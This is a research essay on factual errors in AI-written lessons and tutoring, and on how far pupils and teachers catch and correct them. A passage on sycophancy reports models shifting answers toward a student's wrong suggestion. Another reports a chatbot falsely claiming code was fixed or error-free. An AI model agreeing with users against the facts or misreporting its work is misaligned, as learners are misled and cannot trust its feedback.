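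Some discussions of AI tutors still rely on a much worse result from a trial that Bastani and colleagues ran in Turkish high-school mathematics in the 2023–24 school year. The plain GPT-4 chatbot in that trial gave the right answer only about half the time (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025).

That figure is out of date. GPT-4 answered without the long working-out that current models do first, and in the plain version it had no sample solutions. Today's strongest models rarely fail at school mathematics. In tutoring messages, they are now more likely to misread a pupil's work or the question, as LearnLM did, than to miscalculate.

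| Material and subject | Model and date | Sample | Who judged | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring messages, mathematics (LearnLM Team and Eedi) | LearnLM, May–June 2025 | 3,617 drafts | Tutors and researchers, altered drafts only | 5 drafts (0.14%) |
| Exam feedback, statistics (*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*) | GPT-4, January 2024 | 2,389 messages | Two of the researchers, one of whom marks the real exam | 167 messages (7%) |
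| Quizzes, flashcards and lessons, computing (*Next-Gen Education*) | GPT-4o, published 2025 | 18 sets | Course instructors, informally | Fewer than 10 |
| Long answers, many subjects (OpenAI) | GPT-5 with web search, 2025 | Two public benchmarks | Another model | About 1% of claims |
| Chatbot answers, mathematics (Bastani and colleagues) | GPT-4, 2023–24 | School exercises | The researchers | About half of answers |

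### The Farnsley planner and the Houston complaints

News stories about bad AI material don't give error rates, but they show what can reach pupils when nobody checks it. In August 2026, Farnsley Middle School in Louisville, Kentucky, gave its pupils a printed planner with a map of the United States that labeled Kentucky "Venecky", Louisiana "Lookoong" and South Carolina "Sorth Cuanto". One boy told his mother about it after the first day of school, according to Salon's *Welcome to Venecky?* (2026). The planner also had a distorted periodic table and unreadable phases of the moon. The school told teachers to have pupils tear out pages 19 to 36.

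Parents suspected AI from the start, Schanie reported for the local television station WDRB in *'Venecky' instead of Kentucky*. WDRB later obtained records showing that the school had designed the planner itself and that the district had printed it for more than $3,000 (*New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda*). The district would not say which staff had designed it. Its statement mentioned AI tools only in a list of possible sources of information, and nobody has publicly identified the tool.

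The use of AI is unconfirmed, though it is hard to think of another explanation. People typing map labels may misspell Louisiana, but they don't write "Lookoong". Image models often produced garbled lettering like this.

The complaints from Houston are harder to assess. KTRH's *As Schools Lean on Ai, HISD Parents Find ‘Misinformation’ in School Classwork* (2026) lists a map with misspelled or invented places, a story whose characters change names and a picture of animals that don't look right. The radio station was relaying another outlet's report in September 2026, and it didn't say how many errors there were or name a tool. The best evidence that Houston's lessons contained AI text is a quiz passage about healthy eating with a citation that apparently credited ChatGPT. The opinion site Wonkette repeated that detail from the Houston Chronicle in *Houston Schools' Texas-Imposed 'High Quality'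 Curriculum Is Crap With A Capital CRAP*. The citation doesn't show that anything in the passage was false.

People are also quick to blame AI for errors that a person could have made. The Colorado district that dropped Texas's Bluebonnet lessons had found a map with Houston next to the Florida panhandle. The Texas Tribune reported that a board member called such mistakes "robot errors", but a designer could produce the same map by dragging a label to the wrong place.

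Teachers can also buy faulty material. In *ai slop in the curriculum marketplace*, Schimke mentions two examples from Teachers Pay Teachers, a website where teachers sell lessons to each other. One was an alphabet worksheet with a letter missing, and the other was a poster that showed the inventor of the potato chip as a firefighter in a gas mask. The potato chip probably has no single inventor, since cookbooks described fried potato slices decades before the date usually given for its invention. The poster would still have had that error with a better picture, but nobody would have written about it. News coverage favours errors that anybody can see, so it is a poor guide to which errors are common.

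### Where errors cluster

**Text inside images.** Many image models draw lettering as part of the picture, so a label can look plausible but be misspelled. Newer models spell a few short labels well, but maps and periodic tables have dozens of labels. If a model gets each label right 98% of the time, the chance that it labels all 50 states on a map correctly is about 36%. Adding the labels afterwards with ordinary software avoids the problem.

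Models are more likely to err on facts that rarely appear in their training texts. The date of the French Revolution appears in countless texts and the founding date of a small town's mill in perhaps two or three, but a model can state either date with equal fluency. Many tests also reward a guess more than an admission of ignorance, so the model tends to supply a date. Local history, minor historical figures and exact quotations are therefore risky, and teachers often want them because the textbook leaves them out.

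**Calculations with many steps.** Small risks add up across steps, as they do across map labels. At 99.5% accuracy per step, a 20-step solution has about a 10% chance of containing a mistake. Running code removes most arithmetic errors, but it doesn't help when the model starts from the wrong numbers, as happened with the quartiles in Munich.

**Details of the local curriculum.** The errors with cents and the chi-squared formula were of this kind, since both concerned what the particular course expected. So were the test questions in Punjab that did not match the set textbook. Early reading lessons pose a similar difficulty. Teachers now use AI to write what Schwartz (2026), in *Using AI-Generated Text in Reading Class?*, describes as decodable text, meaning passages for practising the letter-sound connections that pupils are learning. The model needs to know what the class has covered so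 far, because a true passage can still be useless if it's full of spellings the pupils haven't met.

**Recent events.** A model has information about events after its training cutoff only if it looks them up or the user provides it. It will usually search when asked about this month's election, but it may not when asked to simplify an old worksheet about the government. The new version can then present a minister who left office last year as still serving.

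Models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. Arvin (2025) measured this in *"Check My Work?"* by giving models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding that the student thought a particular answer was right. Accuracy fell by as much as 15 percentage points when the student suggested a wrong answer and rose by as much when the student suggested the right one. The effect was much stronger in the smallest model than in GPT-4o.

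The students were simulated and the models are no longer new, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. Its direction is still worrying, because pupils who already understand get better help than those who don't. These errors are also hard for pupils to spot. Ippisch and colleagues cite earlier research in which students had more trouble detecting feedback that wrongly confirmed their answer, which makes sense because few people question being marked correct.

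LearnLM had little opportunity to make this mistake, since the platform had already marked the pupil's answer wrong and given the model the reason. When a pupil pastes homework into a general chatbot and asks whether it looks right, the chatbot has to judge the answer without that information.

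## Whether learners and teachers notice the errors

An error on a worksheet does little harm to a pupil who notices it. The harm from a given error rate therefore depends on uptake, the share of readers who come to believe or use an error they have read. The results of two experiments from 2025 seem to conflict on how high uptake is. In one, people learning statistics missed most of a chatbot's errors and did far worse on their exercises. In the other, people learning mathematics improved even though every feedback message they received contained an error.

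### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested 177 college students and adult learners with a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The researchers had programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics the participants were studying. Participants worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help. They also had an online textbook and a search engine, and a button under every reply let them report a problem. They earned a small bonus for reporting problems.

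Participants had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), even though they had better conditions for catching one than most pupils do. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% of the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

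Some of that gap probably comes from lost help rather than false beliefs. The comparison group had a chatbot that explained things correctly, whereas participants who distrusted a wrong reply had to solve the problem some other way. The study was also quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in ways the statistical analysis had to allow for. But a fall of 30 points or more is too large to dismiss.

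Participants could have checked the replies against the textbook but often saw no need to. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which rarely helps a beginner. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did, partly because it sounded fluent and confident. Participants who trusted it less reported its errors correctly more often.

People who had used chatbots less and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. Practice accuracy fell most among women and among people who knew less about the subject. Results for subgroups of the 177 participants are less certain than the overall result, and Stevens News gives no explanation for the difference between women and men. Undetected errors also lowered participants' belief in their own ability, perhaps because learners who got wrong answers by following the chatbot blamed themselves.

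Li suggests saving such chatbots for later in a course, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test. This is sensible for chatbots, but lesson text often has to introduce a topic, so many of its readers will be those least able to check it.

### Feedback with an error in every message

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. All of the learners worked on twelve mathematics problems on an online tutoring platform. One group received correct feedback from a language model. In a second group, half of the feedback messages contained an error, and in a third group all of them did. The fourth group received no feedback.

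Learners given correct feedback and those given only faulty feedback both improved significantly from the first test to the last, and both groups improved more than learners given no feedback. The group whose feedback was half faulty showed no significant improvement. Learners who got only faulty feedback spent longer on the problems and were more confused than those who got none. The researchers think these learners noticed the errors and so thought harder about the feedback.

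Even if every message contains an error, other statements in it can be correct. A message can explain the right method but contain an arithmetic mistake, and a learner can still use the method.

The researchers' published summary contradicts itself about how useful learners found the feedback. It reports that the all-faulty group found it more useful than the other groups did, but also that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased, so neither statement is safe to rely on. The summary consistently reports that learners rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors.

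### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Steinbach and colleagues compared faulty feedback with no feedback, while Li and colleagues compared a faulty chatbot with a correct one. Faulty help could easily be better than no help and much worse than correct help. This doesn't explain how anyone learned from feedback that always contained an error.

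Whether learners notice errors probably depends partly on how often the errors occur. A learner who finds mistakes in the first two messages will read the third with suspicion. Current models make far fewer errors than that. If 1% of claims are false, a pupil will read about 99 true claims for every false one and so has good reason to trust the text and stop checking. The half-faulty group fits this explanation, because its learners could neither trust the feedback nor dismiss it. But each group had only about 63 people, and a significant gain in one group and not in another may be due to chance.

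Errors are also easier to catch in mathematics. If the feedback gives x = 7 as the solution of 2x + 3 = 15, a learner can substitute 7, get 17 instead of 15 and see the mistake. An equally careful beginner in statistics who reads, incorrectly, that statistical significance gives the probability that a result occurred by chance has no similar test.

Programming learners can also check an answer by running the code. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student who still got an error message after the chatbot had said the problem was solved. The student pasted the message back and received a corrected version with no explanation of the mistake. In another case, the exercise supplied faulty code, and the chatbot replied, after several failed attempts to fix it, that the code had no errors. A student who believed this would have blamed the exercise. Current models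 would rarely fail at a beginner's exercise, but the case shows that learners may not doubt a chatbot when it contradicts the course material.

Reply length may also matter. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment in which learners detected faulty reasoning more often when the chatbot wrote less.

Prior knowledge gives learners only limited protection from errors. In the mathematics experiment, learners who knew more at the start were better at recognising faulty feedback, but prior knowledge did not significantly change how feedback affected their learning. In the statistics experiment, the errors harmed learning more among people who knew less. Fazio, Barber and colleagues, in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, asked people general-knowledge questions two weeks before giving them stories with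 planted errors, such as Franklin inventing the light bulb. On a later test, readers repeated some of the errors even when they had known the right answer beforehand.

Steinbach and colleagues' measure of learning could also miss some harm. They used identical questions before and after the feedback, so the gain shows whether a learner could now solve that same problem. A false rule learned from the feedback might show up only in a different problem, or a month later. The researchers call for work on long-term effects.

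No single factor explains the whole difference. The most convincing combination is that Steinbach's learners met errors constantly and were studying a subject where they could check them. Errors in ordinary model-written material are rare, and many occur in subjects where a novice has nothing to check them against, so the statistics experiment is the better guide to such material.

### Readers rarely look for errors

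Experiments with fiction suggest that extra time and a warning are not enough for readers to catch errors. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, gave students stories containing false facts and later tested their general knowledge. Neither warnings about errors nor easier texts, which should have left more attention for checking, made the students rely on the stories less. *Slowing presentation speed increases illusions of knowledge* reports that readers who saw a story more slowly repeated more of its errors, although they had more time to notice them.

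Making readers judge every sentence did help, but they still repeated about 5% of the errors they had spotted, according to Dreyer (2013), who summarised the experiments for the blog OnFiction. No pupil reads a whole textbook this way. Fiction is an imperfect model of a lesson, since readers may pay little attention to a stray fact in a story, but they also have more reason to doubt a story than a school worksheet.

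Errors in marking a pupil's own answer are especially hard to notice. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) studied students in an introductory computing course who explained in plain English what pieces of code did. A program marked their explanations, and the students then answered slightly changed versions of the same questions.

When the program marked a wrong answer right, students learned less, largely because they did not notice the program's mistake. The screen always showed model answers and a labelled diagram, but many students skimmed or skipped them once they had been told they were right, and those who did read them seemed reluctant to conclude that they had been wrong. The stronger students caught fewer of these mistakes than the weaker ones, and their learning suffered more, possibly because they were more confident in their wrong answers.

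Marking a right answer wrong did less consistent harm. It reduced learning among students who did the exercise as a survey, but not among those who explained their thinking to an interviewer. When it did harm, students had often reworded a good answer until it was too vague to be correct.

Students can notice an AI tutor's mistake by reading an example answer. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a student told an AI tutor that some code removed the items that were not strings (pieces of text). The code removed the strings, but the tutor accepted the statement. The student noticed only after the tutor showed example answers, and then excused the mistake as "expected" from an AI. Other students also tended to excuse tutors' mistakes, particularly when the tutor admitted and corrected them. A student who excuses one mistake may not go back and check the earlier replies.

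### Examples that are wrong on purpose

Teachers sometimes use errors deliberately. A worked example shows a solution step by step, and an erroneous worked example shows a solution with a mistake in it. An algebra sheet might present this:

> Sam solved 3x + 5 = 20 and made a mistake. Sam wrote 3x = 25. What did Sam do wrong?

The pupil has to explain that Sam added 5 to the right side instead of subtracting it. The correct line is 3x = 15, so x = 5. The exercise addresses a common mistake and gives pupils a reason to reject it.

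Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) write in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* that correcting wrong solutions can produce a deeper understanding than studying only correct ones, citing algebra research by Booth and colleagues. They mention Steinbach's result alongside this research and conclude that an error's effect depends on how learners engage with it.

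That is true, but Sam's mistake helps because the pupil is told about it and asked to correct it, and accidental errors come with no such warning. Steinbach's learners apparently noticed the errors on their own, but they took longer and were more confused. Meyer, who worked on that experiment, writes in *AI and learning* (2025) that students can still learn as long as they notice the mistakes, but expects their motivation to fall as mistakes increase. A publisher therefore can't defend an undeclared error as good practice for pupils.

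### What teachers catch

Teachers should catch more errors than their pupils because they know more, but interviews by Farooq and colleagues in Punjab suggest that this depends on having the right book and knowing the subject. All 18 interviewees, including 13 teachers, treated a teacher's review as a condition of using AI material. One teacher who drafts test papers with AI said that checking them against the textbook made AI an asset instead of a risk. Another warned that using AI without knowing the subject "can be highly risky".

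A science teacher who was unfamiliar with differentiation tried twice to teach it with help from AI and failed both times, then succeeded after going back to the textbook. The teacher now reads the textbook first and turns to AI once the topic is clear.

The failures these teachers described were mostly mismatches with the textbook or syllabus. False facts may have been rare in their material, or teachers may mainly catch what they can compare with a printed page. Comparing material with a textbook won't reveal errors the textbook shares or settle claims it leaves out.

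Checking also takes time, and schools provide it unequally. Farooq and colleagues found that four of the five private-school teachers described strong institutional support for using AI, while none of the six government-school teachers did. At one charity-run school, a coordinator reviewed AI-assisted work before teachers used it. These findings are based on the participants' own accounts, and the researchers did not watch anyone check a lesson.

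Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* gives firmer evidence about how teachers check marks. It describes an experiment by Sofoklis Goulas and two colleagues with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as coming from either an AI system or another teacher, and could change the mark. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the fair one if the original was labelled as AI. When it was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

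The teachers seem to have credited a harsh AI marker with more ability, but this explanation is tentative because they rated the marker only after setting their own marks, as Silicon Canals reports. The 22% figure compares how far their corrections fell short under the two labels, not the share of errors they missed. Marking also takes more judgement than correcting a factual error in a lesson, such as a wrong date, which a teacher who knows the right one may correct whatever the source.

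To test lesson checking directly, researchers could give teachers material with planted false claims and count how many the teachers find, with and without a textbook. The British tutoring trial could have produced a similar figure if researchers had re-read the 2,691 drafts that tutors approved. The case of the 1991 Texas history books is discouraging, because an advisory committee recommended them despite their many errors. But the committee's detection rate can't be calculated because the number of errors it caught is unknown.

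### An estimate of uptake

The statistics experiment allows a rough estimate of uptake for plausible errors in new material. The answer depends on what happened among participants who did not report an error:

- If the errors affected only learners who would otherwise have answered correctly, uptake was at least 30%, the smallest gap between the groups (60% right against 30%).
- If the errors affected all learners equally, uptake was between 50% (a fall from 60% right to 30%) and 62% (a fall from 66% to 25%).
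- If everyone who failed to report an error believed it, uptake was 85%.

The highest figure is almost certainly too high, because participants did not necessarily believe every error they left unreported. They may have doubted the reply and looked elsewhere, or noticed the mistake and not bothered to press the button. The lowest figure could also be too high, since some of the gap came from losing correct help. If 5% of spotted errors resurfaced later, as in the fiction experiments, that would add less than one percentage point.

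A reasonable working range for the share of pupils who adopt such an error is therefore 30% to 85%, with a middle estimate of about 55%. If 30 pupils read a worksheet with one such error, between 9 and 26 of them would adopt it, with a middle estimate of 16 or 17.

Younger pupils may be at the upper end, because they know less, get no bonus for finding mistakes and have a teacher telling them to learn the page. A wrong date that a pupil reads in passing is probably nearer the lower end, since the statistics learners needed the chatbot's reply to solve the problem in front of them. Almost no learners adopt an error that anyone can see, such as a map that labels Kentucky "Venecky".

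A class can be likely to catch an error even when each pupil is unlikely to notice it. If each of 30 pupils independently has a 15% chance of spotting a false claim, the chance that at least one spots it is over 99%. If each has a 2% chance, it is about 45%. The real chances are lower because classmates have had the same lessons and tend to miss the same things, and a pupil who notices still has to speak up. A private tutoring message has only one reader, so the chance stays at 15% or 2%.

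## Why learned errors persist after correction

Correcting a false claim in a lesson makes pupils who had learned it use it less, but some will keep using it in their reasoning even if they remember the correction. Psychologists call this persistence the continued influence effect.

Most research on why errors persist after correction uses invented news stories that take a few minutes to read. Other research covers errors that people pick up from tests or have held since childhood. An estimate of the effect for one false sentence on a worksheet has to draw on both.

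### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment uses a story about a fire at a stationery warehouse. Johnson and Seifert ran a well-known version in 1994, and Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated it online with 78 Americans. It has five steps:

1. Participants read 15 short messages about the fire, one at a time, and can't go back.
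2. Message 6 implies that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders played a part in the fire.
3. Message 13 tells two of the three groups that there was no paint or gas in the warehouse. The third group reads instead that the injured firefighters have left hospital.
4. Message 14 gives one of the corrected groups a new cause, arson. The other participants learn only that the hall contained stationery.
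5. Everyone answers six inference questions, six factual questions and two questions about message 13.

The inference questions, such as why the fire spread so quickly, test whether people still rely on the false cause. An answer scores 1 if it blames exploding gas cylinders and 0 if it blames envelopes and bales of paper.

Both corrected groups blamed the paint and gas significantly less often than the uncorrected group. All three groups remembered the other details of the story about equally well, so the difference did not come from poor overall memory.

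Connor Desai and Reimers ran a later and larger experiment, reported in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (2022), in which they gave 365 people the same story as a series of tweets. In the groups that received a correction, 23% to 28% of people recalled it but still blamed the paint or gas at least once. Another 13% to 20% did not recall the correction.

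The researchers then compared the fire story with a new one, in which early reports blamed a van crash on a drunk driver. Of the people who read a corrected fire story, 50% to 81% recalled the correction and used the error anyway, but only 18% to 25% did so with the van crash. Each group had only about 20 people, so the individual percentages are rough. The gap between the stories is still large, even though the researchers had matched their structure, and they could only guess at the reason. An error's persistence seems to depend heavily on which error it is.

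These percentages also overstate persistence, because they count anyone who used the error in even one of seven answers. Persistence is lower when measured by how often people used the error. After a plain correction, people blamed the paint and gas about a third as often as uncorrected readers did, and blamed the drunk driver about a twentieth as often.

### Two explanations

One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the reader's mental model, the picture of causes and effects that people build as they read. If the warehouse held no gas cylinders, for example, the reader no longer knows what exploded. Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022) explain in *Vaccination against misinformation* that people may prefer a complete but wrong story to a correct but incomplete one, so they keep the false cause. If so, a correction should work better when it supplies another cause.

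The other explanation is that people store both the error and the correction but sometimes retrieve only the error. A question about explosions brings gas cylinders to mind automatically, because the idea is familiar. Remembering that the report was false takes more effort. If this explanation is right, errors should resurface when people are hurried or when the correction has faded from memory.

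Both explanations may be right, and the experiments don't clearly favour either. In 2018, Connor Desai and Reimers could not tell whether offering arson as a new cause worked better than a correction alone, because their groups were too small. Their later study tested corrections that explained where the error came from. Both explanations suggest that this detail should help, by making the correction easier to fit into the story or easier to remember. But telling readers that the original report was an honest mistake, or a lie, worked no better than saying it was false. A teacher correcting a date in class probably gains little by explaining that a chatbot made it up, and giving the right date is more useful.

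In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 74 students as they read pairs of short news articles, the second of which corrected the first. In one pair, the first article reported that a fire had been lit deliberately, and the second reported that lightning had caused it. Some corrections included a reminder, which repeated the arson claim before rejecting it. Others gave only the new cause.

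Students spent longer on the second article when it contradicted the first, even after the researchers adjusted for its length. They apparently noticed the conflict and worked to resolve it. With a reminder, they read faster. When asked what caused the event, 53% mentioned that the explanation had changed, compared with 32% without a reminder. Seeing the error and the correction side by side seems to help people remember them together, which fits the retrieval account.

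Afterwards the students rated statements, including one about whether the government should spend more on preventing arson. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the strongest reliance on the original claim, the average was 0.70 with no correction, 0.55 with a plain correction and 0.49 with a reminder.

People who had never read about arson might also support spending money to prevent it, and the study had no group of such people, so a score of 0.49 doesn't mean that half of the error's influence survived. If such a group would have scored 0.40, then the false claim raised the score by 0.30, a plain correction removed half of that increase, and a correction with a reminder removed 70%. A different score for that group would change these shares.

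Corrections also helped good readers more than weak ones. If the same is true in schools, the pupils who struggle with a text will benefit least from a printed correction.

### How much a correction achieves on average

Meta-analyses average the results of many studies, and those on corrections measure the effect in two ways. One compares corrected readers with readers who saw only the error, which shows how much a correction reduces the error's influence. The other compares corrected readers with people who never saw the error, which shows how much of that influence remains.

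*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) combined 65 studies and found that corrections had a moderate average effect, a correlation of 0.35. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants to measure the influence that remains after correction. It found a correlation of −0.05, which is small and only just statistically significant. On average, corrections removed most of the errors' influence in these studies, but such an average can still include cases like the warehouse fire story, where a good deal of the influence remained.

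Science seemed to be an exception. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to correct false claims about science were on average unsuccessful. They estimated a difference of 0.11 standard deviations between the two groups (d = 0.11), which was not significantly different from zero.

The conclusion was misleading because of how the meta-analysis calculated its average. Suppose that people's belief in a false claim rises from 20 out of 100 to 60 after they read it, then falls to 40 after a correction. The correction removed 20 of the 40 added points and left 20. The meta-analysis counted the points removed as positive and the points left as negative, then averaged the two. In this example the average is zero, even though the correction removed half of the claim's effect.

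Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, separated what corrections removed from what remained and found averages of 0.48 and 0.39, respectively. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied that they had never claimed corrections have no effect, and put the average effect of a correction at 0.39.

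Their reasons for combining the numbers were that only 28% of the experiments had measured both correction and persistence, and that each set of results looked biased. Studies of correction seemed to be missing failures, and studies of persistence seemed to be missing cases where little persisted. Those are real problems, but a teacher still can't judge from an average near zero whether corrections work. The separate figures give at least a rough answer. Simmons warns against quoting even those figures because the underlying studies differ so much. They are best taken as a sign that corrections about science remove a substantial part of an error's influence and leave a substantial part behind.

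### Errors from tests and from childhood

People tend to correct errors about simple facts more readily when they had been sure of them, which psychologists call the hypercorrection effect. One likely reason is that they are surprised to be wrong and so pay more attention to the right answer.

*Memory and truth* describes an experiment in which people answered questions, rated their confidence and then saw an answer in red, which they later tried to recall. When their own answer was wrong and the red one was right, confidence had a real but modest correlation with later recall (0.29). When their own answer was right and the red one was false, the correlation was 0.11, which could be due to chance. The two correlations did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that people treat false corrections differently from true ones.

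Corrections of confident errors can also wear off. Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh reported in 2011 that the hypercorrection effect was still present a week later, but that people were by then getting more questions wrong again. When they got one wrong, they were more likely to repeat their original error if they had been confident in it. A pupil who was sure that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991 may give the right year straight after the correction and the wrong one in next week's test.

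Multiple-choice tests can teach errors because students read several false answers for every true one. Roediger and Marsh found in 2005 that taking such a test helped students recall right answers later, but also led them to give some of the test's wrong options as answers, more often when the questions had offered more wrong options. Telling students the right answers after the test reduces this harm, but if the answer key is wrong, the feedback confirms a false option.

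Some misconceptions survive years of education. In 2012 Shtulman and Valcarcel asked 150 college-educated adults to judge scientific statements as true or false as fast as they could. They were slower and less accurate when a statement conflicted with how the world looks to a child. For example, "the Earth revolves around the Sun" was harder than "the Moon revolves around the Earth", although educated adults know both are true. Later work by Shtulman and Harrington found the same delay among professional scientists, who had learned the science without erasing the older idea.

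Learning related facts is often not enough to correct a false belief. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* reviews attempts to correct teachers' false beliefs about the brain. In one study, trainee biology teachers who took a neuroscience course believed common myths as much at the end as at the start. Trainees on the course who also read texts explaining how the science contradicted each myth did better. Similarly, if a school replaces a faulty worksheet without pointing out the error, pupils may keep the false belief, since they can read the new version without noticing that it contradicts the old one.

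### What makes a correction work

A correction should say what is true as well as what is false. Walter and Murphy found a stronger effect for corrections that appealed to coherence (0.55) than for corrections in general (0.35). Buczel and colleagues say that combining a replacement explanation with a warning about misinformation works best. Even this doesn't remove the error's influence entirely, and a replacement sometimes has no effect.

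They also point out that a credible replacement is often hard to find outside the laboratory. Investigators may know that gas cylinders did not cause a fire long before they know what did. Finding a replacement is easier in lessons, because the teacher can nearly always look up the right date or formula.

Refutation texts combine these elements. A refutation text states a false belief, says that it is false and explains what is true instead. For the error about the heart in the invented biology lesson, it might read:

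> The left ventricle has a much thicker wall than the right because it pumps blood around the whole body, while the right pumps blood only to the lungs. You may have read that the left ventricle has the thinner wall, but this is wrong.

This format probably works because the reader has both ideas in mind at once and can see that they conflict. If the correction said only that the left ventricle has a thick wall, a pupil might not connect it with the earlier sheet.

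Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, combined 44 comparisons and found that refutation text had an average benefit of 0.41 standard deviations over other ways of learning the material. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, searched more widely, included unpublished work and found 71 articles, with an average benefit of 0.37 standard deviations. With a benefit of that size, the average reader of a refutation text would score higher than about 64% of people who read an ordinary text on the same subject.

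Refutation texts have a reliable benefit on average, but it is hard to predict in any one classroom. Danielson and colleagues estimate that a new study could find anything from a harm of 0.53 to a benefit of 1.26. *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology* reports a seminar in which medical students learned no more from refutation texts than from standard ones. Most of the studies used university students. Only a few tested younger pupils, and for them the benefit was significant when researchers compared scores after reading but not when they compared each group's improvement.

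It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Danielson and colleagues found no sign that it depended on the delay before the test, and they cite one study in which it lasted six months. But *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* describes an earlier experiment in which refutation texts corrected working teachers' misconceptions about education at first, and then the whole effect disappeared within a month. The texts also did not change the teachers' plans to use methods based on those misconceptions. Those teachers had probably encountered the misconceptions many times at work, whereas a pupil may have seen a worksheet error only once.

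Buczel and colleagues report that repeating a correction works better than giving it once if people have met the error repeatedly, but not if they have met it only once. A pupil who read a false sentence in one lesson may need to hear the correction only once, but a pupil who copied the error into a notebook and revised from it for a fortnight probably needs reminding.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when they were delayed, when the error had come from a credible source and when people had encountered it several times. All three conditions are common in schools, where pupils trust their textbooks, revise from them and may not hear about a mistake until months later. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the error, so a teacher who handed out a worksheet with an error is a good person to correct it, and should do so soon.

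A correction works about equally well whether it begins with the false claim or the true one. Some advisers recommend starting with the fact, and others worry that repeating an error at all will make it more familiar and so more believable. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues ran four experiments, reported in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (2021), and concluded that the format hardly matters as long as the correction contains the main elements.

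In one of the experiments, 588 Americans read an article containing myths about climate change and then a correction. Their knowledge afterwards averaged 3.54 out of 5 when the correction began with the myth, 3.64 when it began with the fact and 3.50 when it gave only the facts. Those differences could easily be due to chance. The fact-first version did better on one question, which asked what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The correction gave the figure as 97%. People who read the fact first answered 89% on average, and people who read the myth first answered 77%. The researchers caution that a single question may be unreliable.

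Some writers recommend a "truth sandwich", which puts the error between two statements of the fact. In two experiments with 1,046 people, *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* found that the format worked well, but no better than stating the error and then the facts. Danielson and colleagues found no widespread tendency for refutations to backfire, so teachers need not avoid naming the mistake.

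### An estimate of persistence

Persistence here means the share of an error's influence that remains after a pupil receives a clear correction. If a class would use an error 100 times in its written work without a correction and 30 times with one, persistence is 30%. The experiments and meta-analyses give four rough values. The last row of the table converts the two correlations into standard deviations (0.35 becomes 0.75, and 0.05 becomes 0.10) so they can be added.

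| Evidence | Arithmetic | Influence remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse fire, plain correction, two experiments (Connor Desai and Reimers) | 1 ÷ 2.9 and 1 ÷ 2.8 | 34% and 35% |
| Van crash, plain correction (Connor Desai and Reimers) | 1 ÷ 19 | 5% |
| Science misinformation (Simmons) | 0.39 ÷ (0.39 + 0.48) | 45% |
| Misinformation of all kinds (Walter and Murphy; Walter and Tukachinsky) | 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.75) | 12% |

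The comparisons in the bottom two rows are especially loose, because the evidence for what corrections removed and what they left behind comes partly or wholly from different studies. The fire and crash figures come from single experiments, but each experiment compares people who read the same story.

Several things should make a lesson error easier to correct than these figures suggest. The teacher can supply the right fact, and pupils expect teachers to correct them. Few pupils have any stake in the date of a treaty, whereas some of the science studies covered subjects on which people hold strong views, such as vaccines and climate change. Walter and Murphy found that corrections had a much larger effect on misinformation that researchers had made up (0.48) than on real-world misinformation (0.14), and a false sentence that a pupil encountered last week is more like the made-up kind.

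Old misconceptions are a poor guide to how long most lesson errors will persist. The Sun appears to cross the sky every day, which reinforces the childhood idea that it circles the Earth, but nothing in a pupil's life supports a wrong date for the Berlin Wall. The exception is an error that agrees with what pupils already believe. A worksheet that says summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun strengthens a common misconception, and correcting the worksheet will not remove the reasons pupils already had for believing it.

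The fire and crash experiments tested people within minutes, but a school exam may come months later, when a pupil remembers the sheet but not the correction. An error can also lead to other errors. A pupil who learned that the left ventricle has the thinner wall may have concluded that pumping blood around the body takes little force, and may still believe this after correcting the fact about the wall. Retracted claims may have little or no lasting effect on impressions of people. *Did he or didn't he?* combined three experiments on retracted claims about a person and found no conclusive evidence of continued influence, which is another reason not to expect errors to persist equally in all cases.

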